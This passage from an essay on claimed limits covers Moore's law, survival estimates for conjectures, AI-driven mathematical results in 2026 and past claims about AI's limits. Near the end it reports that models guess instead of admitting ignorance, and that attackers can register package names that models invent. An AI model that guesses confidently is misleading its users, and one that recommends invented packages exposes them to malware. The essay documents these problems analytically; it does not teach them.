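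Part of Gelsinger's forecast still came true because of parallel chips. Processors had a billion transistors well before 2010, and graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, reached a trillion operations a second in 2008. But extra cores help a program only if programmers can divide its work, so calculations in which each step depends on the previous one gained very little.

### Loose and tight limits

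Markov distinguishes *tight* limits, which are close enough to current practice to constrain what engineers do, from *loose* ones, which are so far away that engineers can ignore them. He finds that engineers can often circumvent the limits of a particular technology, and that limits derived from basic physics are mostly very loose. Moore's law could continue for another 150 years under one such bound and 600 years under another. In 2014 the industry itself estimated 10 to 20 years, based on cost as well as technology.

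His best example of a fairly tight limit comes from a paper by David Fisher (1988) on parallel computing, which chip-makers turned to after 2004. Suppose a calculation that takes *T* steps on one processor is spread over any number of processors on a flat chip. In *t* steps a signal can reach only about *t*² of them, and each can do at most *t* steps of work, so *t*³ must be at least about *T*. A calculation that takes a trillion steps on one processor therefore takes at least about 10,000 steps on the chip. Stacking processors in three dimensions lowers this to about 1,000. Many calculations need far more steps than these minimums.

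As in microscopy, getting past one limit exposed others, which Markov calls "secondary limits". Larger lenses reduced the depth of focus. Adding cores required more communication, and by 2014 between 50 and 80 per cent of the gates in fast chips boosted signals along the wires instead of calculating. Transistors also shrank faster than their power consumption fell, so designers had to keep part of every chip switched off at any given moment. Each of these problems reduced the benefit of the next improvement, but none stopped progress outright.

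### Moore's law in 2026

The doubling every two years that people now call Moore's law is a slowdown that Moore predicted. In 1965 he expected the number of components on a chip to double every year until 1975, and it roughly did. In 1975 he forecast a slower pace because designers had eliminated nearly all the unused space on a chip. He expected the slowdown to begin around 1980, because memory chips that were about to appear would keep up the old rate until then. Those chips turned out to lose data when stray alpha particles hit them and never went on sale, so the slowdown began immediately.

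Chip-makers are still introducing finer processes. According to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC plans to start large-scale production of a process called A16 around the end of 2026, A14 in 2028, and A13 and A12 in 2029. Chen (2026), in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*, adds that trial production of A14 should begin in 2027. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reports that customers can already design chips for A14.

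The gains are modest by older standards. Compared with TSMC's N2P process, A14 will either make chips up to 14 per cent faster or cut their power by up to 23 per cent, and it will fit 1.28 times as much memory into the same area. A generation of Dennard scaling doubled the density, made switching 40 per cent faster and cut the energy of each switch by 64 per cent, all at once. If a generation takes two years, memory density now takes five to six years to double.

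Moore's law has held fairly well for the number of transistors in a product, but badly for the number in a given area. Nvidia's largest chip had about 3 billion transistors in 2010 and 208 billion in 2024, a doubling every 2.3 years, although the later chip consists of two pieces of silicon joined together.

In 1995, cost was the limit that worried Moore most. The price of a typical production tool had risen from about $12,000 in 1968 to a projected $12 million, and he expected finance to control the pace of progress from then on. The newest lithography machines cost more than $350 million, and IT之家 cites a forecast that wafer prices will rise by up to 20 per cent in 2027.

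### Why one limit fell and the other held

Competent engineers in the same industry made both sets of predictions using correct physics. The lithographers mistakenly treated the specifications of current products as fixed. But the thermal voltage depends only on temperature and two constants of nature, so no supplier could improve it.

Anyone who checked the assumptions one at a time, as Scherzer did with his theorem, could have told these two limits apart. But even the voltage limit depends on assumptions that engineers can avoid. They can cool a chip far below room temperature, or use quantum tunnelling to build transistors that can switch more sharply. Neither approach has replaced the ordinary transistor so far.

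The forecast of 20 gigahertz is relevant because Gelsinger reasoned much as people do when they argue from broken limits. He knew of a serious physical obstacle and knew that his company's earlier forecast had been far too low, and he bet that engineers would overcome the obstacle in time. His industry had a better record than almost any other, yet his forecast was about five times too high. Popular histories of Moore's law seldom say much about this, partly because the law is about the number of transistors, which kept rising. Someone who counts only the predicted ends of Moore's law will find a long run of wrong predictions, but will miss the warning about power, which was correct.

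## How long limits take to fall

Lithographers passed some of their limits within about five years, Abbe's formula stood for more than a century, and Carnot's bound still stands after two centuries. A forecast based on the average lifetime of the limits that fell would be too short, because it would leave out every limit that still stands. Medical statisticians have a method for including such censored cases, and it also works for limits.

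### Including the limits that still stand

Here is a toy example with seven limits:

| Limit | Years observed | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov's guess about multiplication | 4 | Broken |
| 0.2-micron limit of optical lithography | 5 | Broken |
| The *n* log *n* bound on multiplication | 55 | Broken |
| Scherzer's theorem | 62 | Broken |
| Landauer's bound | 65 | Standing |
| Abbe's formula | 121 | Broken |
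| Carnot's bound | 202 | Standing |

The list is a hand-picked mixture of physics, engineering and mathematics, so it gives no base rate for anything. It only shows the arithmetic.

Landauer's and Carnot's bounds are censored cases, because we know only that they last at least 65 and 202 years respectively. Without them, two of the five limits fell within ten years (40 per cent). Including them lowers the share to two of seven (29 per cent).

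Simple counting works here only because both standing limits are more than ten years old. Suppose we add an eighth limit, which someone claimed in 2023 and which still stands. Two out of eight is 25 per cent, but that treats the new limit as if it had already lasted ten years. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each case only for as long as someone has observed it:

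1. Put the durations in order.
2. At each duration where a limit fell, count the limits that had lasted that long and were still under observation. These are the limits *at risk*.
3. Work out what share of them got past that point.
4. Multiply all the shares so far to get the share still standing.

For the original seven limits, this gives:

| Years | At risk | Share that got past | Still standing |
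|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6/7 | 86% |
| 5 | 6 | 5/6 | 71% |
| 55 | 5 | 4/5 | 57% |
| 62 | 4 | 3/4 | 43% |
| 121 | 2 | 1/2 | 21% |

Only two limits are at risk at 121 years, because Landauer's bound has stood for only 65 years so far. The half-life is 62 years, when the share of limits still standing first drops below half. Without the two standing limits, the half-life would be 55 years and no limit would survive past 121. The eighth limit, from 2023, changes none of these figures because it has been observed for only three years, less time than any broken limit took to fall.

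Several of the dates are open to correction. Scherzer's limit lasted 61 years if we count to July 1997. Abbe's lasted 119, 121 or 126 years, depending on which later invention counts as the break. Kolmogorov made his guess in the 1950s, so it may have lasted longer than four years. These corrections lower the half-life from 62 years to 61. The ten-year figure stays at 29 per cent because no limit's lifespan moves across the ten-year mark.

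The definition of a break makes more difference. Scherzer published the way around his own theorem 11 years after the theorem itself. If that publication counts as the break, the half-life drops to 55 years, and the share of limits that fell within 12 years rises from 29 to 43 per cent. With only seven cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 29 per cent would run from about 4 to 71 per cent, even if the cases were a random sample.

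The method also assumes that a censored limit faces the same future risk of falling as any other limit that has lasted as long. This is hard to believe when a list mixes a law of thermodynamics with an engineering estimate, but easier when all the claims are of one kind.

### A half-life for conjectures

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied the method to mathematical conjectures, statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. In 2014 its researchers listed conjectures from Wikipedia, with the dates when each was proposed and, where applicable, resolved. They updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fits the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

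On an exponential curve, the chance of a resolution within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/117), or about 3 per cent in five years, 6 per cent in ten and 14 per cent in 25. The chance doesn't depend on age, so a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week. This is a little surprising, because we would expect mathematicians to solve the easy problems first, which should make old problems less likely to be resolved than new ones. Perhaps better tools have offset this effect, or perhaps the list is too small to show it.

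The sample consists of conjectures that people remember, which Bergal says could distort the result in several ways. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the estimated half-life too short, or ones that were especially hard, which would make it too long. Conjectures solved very recently are probably over-represented too, and the last hundred years contain few data points. Nobody knows the net effect, so 117 years is best read as "about a century", as the study summarises it.

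The figure is also difficult to apply to limits because mathematicians can resolve a conjecture by proving it or by disproving it. If the conjecture says that something cannot be done, a proof makes the limit permanent. If one in five such conjectures is false, about 1 per cent of them would fall in ten years, while nearly 5 per cent would become theorems. A proved limit can't fall later, so it is no longer a censored case. Statisticians would call the proof a competing risk, and a Kaplan–Meier estimate that treats proved limits as still unbroken overestimates how many will eventually break.

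### Believed bounds and proved bounds

Multiplication shows how a bound can look settled without a proof. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov guessed that no method could do substantially better, mainly because nobody had found a better one in thousands of years. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, who was 23, found a substantially faster method.

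Scientific American illustrates Karatsuba's method with 12 × 34. The school method uses four products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's uses three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves 10, the sum of the two products he skipped, and 300 + 100 + 8 gives 408. The reduction grows with longer numbers, because each of the three products can be split in the same way. For numbers of 1,024 digits, ten rounds of halving reduce about a million digit multiplications to about 59,000.

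In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-digit integers to *n* log *n* log log *n*, and conjectured that the true minimum was *n* log *n*. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published an algorithm that reached *n* log *n* in 2021. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that this was "widely believed to be optimal". On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by one of its models, that takes about *n* (log *n*)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey remarks that, unlike this result, most of the others in the release were expected to be true.

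An ε this small makes no practical difference. Even ignoring the algorithm's overheads, log *n* would have to reach 2 to the power 2¹⁸² before the new method took half as many steps as the old one, and no computer could store such a number. Harvey still calls the gap huge, because it is exponentially larger than any improvement since 1971. Any gain, however small, refutes the belief that no method could beat *n* log *n*.

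The bound on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, broke on the same day, but this time a proved bound replaced it within weeks. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n* operations for *n* samples. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes the October results on multiplication and the Fourier transform as breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, adds that the old method is no longer the fastest, but only in a "VERY theoretical sense".

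On 24 November OpenAI settled the question for linear circuits, the standard model of such calculations. Each gate computes a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the transform needs at least about *n* times the square root of log *n* gates, and that barely more than that is enough. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing machine-checkable mathematics.

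Jacques Morgenstern had proved in 1973 that the transform needs about *n* log *n* gates if no weight in the circuit is larger than one. His theorem is still true, so the new circuits must use larger weights. They get around his limit the same way engineers got around Scherzer's. People had wrongly come to believe that the bound held even without the condition on weights.

No search will find a linear circuit that beats the new bound, so going faster will require a different kind of calculation. The gap between the old bound and the new one is also modest. For a signal of a million samples, log *n* is roughly 20 and its square root is roughly 4.5, so Maier puts the largest possible saving at a factor of four to five, before counting overheads that could easily cancel it.

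### Problems solved and problems attempted

The AI Impacts data end in 2020, before AI systems could solve open research problems. By late 2026 they were solving famous ones. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture. With a half-life of 117 years, a conjecture has a 37 per cent chance of staying open for 167 years, as this one did, so its proof alone would not disprove the old rate. The number of other problems solved in the same months is much harder to reconcile with that rate.

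But a list of solved problems has the same defect as a list of broken limits, because it leaves out the failures. The mathematician Terence Tao, who keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the problems posed by Paul Erdős, said in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not." Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quotes him on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey that lists open problems reported as solved with AI, warns against treating its list as a definitive count.

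Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website, which makes it possible to count failures as well as successes. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running an AI system on 700 problems that the site marked as open. The system answered 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) divides these into five apparently new solutions and eight that the system found in existing literature. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) both count four new solutions. On either count, the system found new solutions to less than 1 per cent of the 700 problems. *From Solvers to Research* points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because it mixes proving with looking things up, and because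 "open" on the site means only that nobody had recorded a solution there.

In May another DeepMind team announced that its system had resolved 9 of 353 problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine were formal statements from seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously resolved four of those problems. Some of the other statements were single parts of a problem or easier variants.

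Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom then ran a trial. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures in advance for their interest and difficulty, and five AI models each tried every conjecture once, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A result counted only if the model proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more, including a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. Three of the five results were proofs and two were disproofs.

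In its October release, OpenAI published papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

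| Trial in 2026 | Attempted | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January | 700 problems | 4 or 5 | Under 1% |
| DeepMind, May | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt at $300 | 68 conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 conjectures | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 problems | About 234 | 6% |

At the old half-life, mathematicians would take about ten years to resolve 6 per cent of a set of conjectures. OpenAI's model used, on average, the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If AI systems solved 6 per cent of the remaining problems every year, the half-life would be between 11 and 12 years, about a tenth of the old one.

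These shares depend heavily on the choice of problems. In the second round of First Proof, a test of research questions that its contributors had already solved but not published, 7 of 10 received at least one passing grade. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45 per cent success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A different set of problems or a larger budget could explain why that rate was so much higher than the shares above.

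An attempt that stops because its budget has run out is censored, since we learn only that the problem costs more than that to solve. A Kaplan–Meier estimate can therefore use dollars in place of years. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending at an older model's prices. The actual prices were about twice as high, so each unsuccessful attempt in their main run cost about $550. The 3 per cent figure represents the two of 68 conjectures that the model had resolved by $300. It resolved a third at $405, so a larger budget raises the figure somewhat.

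Bloom's website offers less conclusive evidence on whether the pace has changed. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) counts 685 open problems among 1,105 at the end of October 2025, and by August 2026 there were 652 among 1,217. The number of open problems fell by 33 while Bloom added 112 problems to the site, so between 33 problems (if all the additions were already solved) and 145 (if all were open) changed status in that period. That is about three to fifteen a month, so we cannot tell from these totals alone whether AI sped things up.

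### Whether the old rates still apply

Years are only a stand-in for the amount of work people do, as Fahrbach argued about theories. The 117-year figure comes from conjectures that a limited number of mathematicians worked on when they had time. AI systems can now try thousands of problems in one run, so the figure is no longer a good guide to how long a conjecture will last.

However, more attempts help only up to a point. GPT-6 Astra completed two to five attempts on each of 56 conjectures it had not resolved, and all 172 attempts failed. But it resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. A given model seems to solve most of what it can fairly quickly, and after that a better model matters more than another try. The 6 per cent in OpenAI's release may therefore be a one-time gain from the problems within one model's reach. It could become a yearly rate only if models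 kept improving.

Any success rate measured in 2026 was soon out of date. Of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, only the newest solved anything. The October release proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out, and a proof of the full hypothesis followed in November.

Faster solving does not necessarily mean that limits fall faster, because some of the solutions prove limits. Several of the best-known results from the autumn concern what computers cannot do, or cannot do quickly:

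| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiplication needs *n* log *n* steps | Broken |
| The Fourier transform needs *n* log *n* operations | Broken, and a lower bound proved |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis: a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, takes exponential time | Broken |
| Unique Games Conjecture: many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate | Proved |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture: one class of quantum speed-ups does not exist | Proved |
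| VP ≠ VNP: small arithmetic circuits cannot compute a quantity called the permanent | Proved |
| Matrix multiplication can take barely more than *n*² steps | Disproved |

Unlike the first three rows, the last row shows a limit being established rather than broken. For more than fifty years, researchers had hoped to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices almost as fast as they could write down their entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the OpenAI proof that the number of steps must grow as *n* to the power 9/4, which sets a limit where many people had expected none. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, more than four decades after Leslie Valiant proposed it.

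In this table three limits fell, three became theorems and one is new. The table lists results that commentators found striking, so these proportions mean little, but it does show that the same search can both break and establish limits. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21 per cent. That is not the share of limits that fell, because an algorithm that breaks a limit is usually not a counterexample in their sense, and many of the counterexamples have nothing to do with limits.

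Breaking a limit may leave the task almost as hard as before. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that the running time of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis grows roughly exponentially in *n*/√(log *n*), where *n* is the number of variables. For a puzzle with a million variables, this divides the exponent by about four, but a computer would still never finish.

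Limits in engineering are different because someone has to build the device that breaks them. If an AI system had given Scherzer his solution on the day he published the theorem, but the engineering had gone no faster, his limit would still have stood for half a century. AI may speed up engineering too, but we can't tell by how much from the number of conjectures solved.

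## Limits claimed for AI and what became of them

People have been claiming limits for AI since the 1960s. Some of the claims are about one model, some about one method and some about every digital computer, but they sound alike when shortened to "AI can't do this". Whether a claim failed often depends on which of the three its author meant.

### Dreyfus on chess

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described AI as a field that had started well and then stalled. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960, the chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus noted that two years before Simon's deadline, no program could "play even amateur chess".

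That remark describes the programs of 1965. Dreyfus's claim that there is a limit rests on an argument about how a program judges a chess position. A program can't calculate every continuation, so it needs rules of thumb about such things as danger. But whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is possible, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that a program that defines each term separately will play crudely, while one that tries to take everything into account will get stuck in a loop and never move. People avoid the problem by leaving terms vague until they need them, which he thought a digital computer, by definition, could not do.

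In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Greenblatt had added fifty heuristics to an earlier design, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur. His defeat therefore showed only that a program could play amateur chess. The museum also reports that an earlier MIT program could beat amateurs by 1962. If so, Dreyfus's description of the field was out of date when he published it.

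The game did not refute Dreyfus's argument, because he had not said how well a heuristic program could play before it reached its limit. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching so many positions that it could win with much cruder judgments than his. Dreyfus had conceded that only practical obstacles prevented a computer from solving chess by calculation. Faster machines therefore got around his limit without the human kind of judgment he described.

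In the same paper, Dreyfus made the broader claim that no program for a digital computer could translate in context, answer riddles or recognise distorted patterns. That claim lasted for about half a century. Language models now translate and answer riddles on digital computers, though not by following the hand-written rules he was criticising. Dreyfus had quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a computer whose individual components do not carry out simple, easily described functions. That describes a neural network fairly well, but neural networks turned out to run on ordinary digital computers.

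### The walls reported since 2022

The first of the three "walls" Lovely counts comes from "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a March 2022 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus argued that deep learning was unreliable and needed to be combined with programs that manipulate symbols. The title gives no quantity or date, but it was wrong as a claim about progress, because GPT-4 appeared a year later and was much more capable than its predecessors. Many current systems do use symbolic programs such as calculators and proof checkers, so some of the later progress is of the kind he recommended.

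Marcus's own recent assessment, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), is mostly about money. He recalls warning in 2023 that AI companies would face price wars and struggle to make profits, and admits that their high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He still considers models unreliable and poor at following instructions, but allows that they may be improving. His financial warnings may prove right, but a technology can improve quickly while its makers lose money.

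In November 2024 several news organisations reported that making models bigger was bringing diminishing returns. This claim about one method may well have been true, but outsiders can't check it because companies seldom publish disappointing training runs. Reuters described OpenAI and its rivals as already seeking a new path. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, which provided the way around the limit. Commentators who concluded that AI as a whole had hit a wall were extending the claim well beyond its scope.

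The third round of claims followed GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which disappointed many people. *New Scientist* said its modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing. The *New Yorker* and the *Financial Times* phrased their headlines as questions, which can't turn out to be false. Within about a year, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, so *New Scientist* had concluded too much from one release.

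### Claims that language models cannot plan or reason

Planning, in this research, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. A group at Arizona State University titled a 2022 workshop paper "Large language models still can't plan". *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned the work into a reusable test of about 26,250 prompts, with software to check the answers, and found that even the best models did badly.

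The group later went from reporting test results to claiming a limit. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning" or check their own plans. On average, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans worked. In one version of the block-stacking test, it solved 206 of 600 problems, but only 26 when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, so the researchers concluded that the models were recalling roughly similar plans.

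They also argued from how language models work. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spends the same time on each token however hard the problem is, so they concluded that it cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. They anticipated the reply that a model could write out its reasoning first, and answered that this changes the question. They had also found that prompting models to do this hardly helped.

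By mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) had reported that the best models solved 63.4 per cent of the problems but still struggled in complex domains. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) then set a much harder test, with 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains. Its block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

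| | Tasks solved (of 360) | Solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5, supposedly a sign of a slowdown, solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1. This comparison somewhat overstates GPT-5's own advance, because OpenAI had released other reasoning models in between.

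The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves was therefore false, and it stood for about 18 months if we count to GPT-5. The observation behind it still holds, because a reasoning model also does a roughly fixed amount of work per token. But the model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more when the names were disguised. This written-out reasoning, which Kambhampati and colleagues had treated as a side issue, allowed models to overcome the limit.

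Some of their argument still holds. A language model can't guarantee that its plan is valid, so Corrêa and colleagues needed an outside checker, much as Kambhampati and colleagues had recommended. Conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. They also typically take seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Gemini often recognised four of the eight disguised domains, so remembering them may have helped. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were disguised. The experiment did not test whether models can check their own plans.

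In February 2025, *Line Goes Up?* made the broader criticism that language models lack reasoning that stays the same under irrelevant changes of wording or format, and that reasoning models do not solve this in general. The disguised planning tasks partly test this. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 per cent fewer tasks when they were disguised, GPT-5 26 per cent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6 per cent fewer. The best model has nearly overcome the weakness in planning, but these results don't show whether the same is true of other kinds of reasoning.

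*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), tested reasoning models on larger and larger versions of four puzzles. Past a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving *n* disks from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

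*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the Apple team's test measured the ability to write out long answers more than reasoning. Listing the solution to the puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and the team's limit of about 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move. In preliminary trials, models that had to write a short program to solve the same puzzle nearly always succeeded. This is a good objection for large puzzles, but the Apple team reported that the decline in effort began well below the token limit.

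Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Apple test on newer models. Even a rerun might not settle the claim, because "beyond certain complexities" doesn't specify a problem size that future models will be unable to solve. Any solver with a finite budget, including a person working by hand, fails at some size.

By contrast, no experiment could refute Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 claim that training a model only on the form of language "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts their proof if "meaning" is a relation between language and something outside it. On that definition, a system could translate perfectly without involving any meaning, so the proof sets no limit on what the system can do with text.

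Here are the claims in order of date:

| Claim | Scope | Ground | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965: a heuristic chess program must play crudely or loop | Digital computers | Philosophical argument | Circumvented by faster search | 2 years to amateur level, 31 to world champion |
| 1965: no program can translate in context | Digital computers | Philosophical argument | False; neural networks replaced hand-written rules | About 50 years |
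| 2020: training on form alone cannot teach meaning | One training method | Proof from a definition | Standing, but predicts nothing about performance | – |
| March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | One method | Unreliability of current models | False about progress; reliability still disputed | 1 year |
| 2022: language models "still can't plan" | Models of the time | Tests | True when made; later models can | About 3 years |
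| February 2024: language models cannot plan by themselves | All models that write token by token | Tests and an argument about computation | False; the argument was circumvented | 18 months |
| November 2024: bigger models bring diminishing returns | One method | Companies' unpublished results | Possibly true; circumvented by reasoning models | None |
| February 2025: language models lack robust reasoning | Language models, including reasoning models | Tests with altered problems | Largely overcome in planning; otherwise unsettled | About 1 year |
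| June 2025: accuracy collapses beyond some complexity | Reasoning models of early 2025 | Puzzle tests | Apparently never retested | – |
| August 2025: AI progress is slowing down | The whole field | One product release | False | Within a year |

None of these claims is based on a law of physics, and the only proof among them concerns the meaning of a word. Most of the others generalise from the models or programs of their day, which are weak evidence for a lasting limit. Their failure therefore gives little reason to doubt a limit with better support.

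### Weaknesses still standing in late 2026

Models still guess when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on the factual questions it fails to answer correctly, instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 per cent. In October it was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. This range suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing if they prioritise it. But a low rate doesn't mean a model knows more, because a model that declined every question would score zero.

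Invented software packages are a more persistent version of the same problem. When a model writes code, it sometimes tells the user to install a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and put malware there. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeats an earlier study with five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, and 199,840 pieces of output. The rates at which these models invent packages differ less from one another, but they are still about the same as those of the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented 104 of the same names.

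Another study checked an AI-written autobiography against records of the subject's life. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) repeated the exercise with two 2026 models on 60 sampled days. With the inputs used in 2025, every day's account still failed the check. But those inputs included little about each day beyond a quotation, so the models had to invent most of the scene. Because every account failed, the test also couldn't show whether the newer models had improved slightly.

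Other failures disappear quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that in March 2026, models applying rules with chains of exceptions sometimes turned down people who qualified. In a repeat of the test, GPT-5.4 answered all 74 cases in one set correctly, including the kind it had failed before. Several of the paper's other results also failed to replicate after six weeks, although the developers had announced no new version.

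Research ability is harder to test. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so we can't tell whether they could have invented it. Later tests will have the same problem, because a published method soon enters the training data of the next models. A single task is also weak evidence about research ability in general.

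The oldest weakness here dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and his colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misidentify a picture. Researchers have worked on defences against these "adversarial examples" ever since. In one standard test, an attacker may shift each colour value in a small picture by up to 8 steps out of 255. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and his colleagues reached about 74 per cent accuracy under such attacks, compared with more than 90 per cent on unaltered pictures. They estimated that larger models and more data would raise accuracy under attack to only about 90 per cent. People's accuracy also levels off near 90 per cent, partly because some attacks change what the picture shows. The estimate is a more useful limit claim than most in the table because it gives a number that later work can test.

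Image recognition still spread into everyday products during those years. A weakness can therefore last more than a decade without stopping the field, though it matters a great deal wherever someone has a reason to attack the system.

### How the record is selected

The table includes these claims because people remember them, and people remember the boldest versions. *MacHack Attack*, an account on Chess.com, credits Dreyfus with saying in 1965 that no program could beat even a ten-year-old at chess. The story may have grown out of his report of the 1960 game, which was about one program, because a claim about all programs made a better story after a program had beaten him.

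The Apple paper had a similar reception. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) mentioned both the collapse and the rebuttals in its subheading. Shojaee and colleagues also reported a less quotable finding, that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty. If bold claims fail more often than careful ones, a list compiled from quotations will exaggerate how often critics are wrong.

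Scientific papers introduce a different distortion when they make current systems seem less capable than they are, which Bowman calls "underclaiming". His main example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to a reading test and found that the best systems did badly. On one version, the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same version, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

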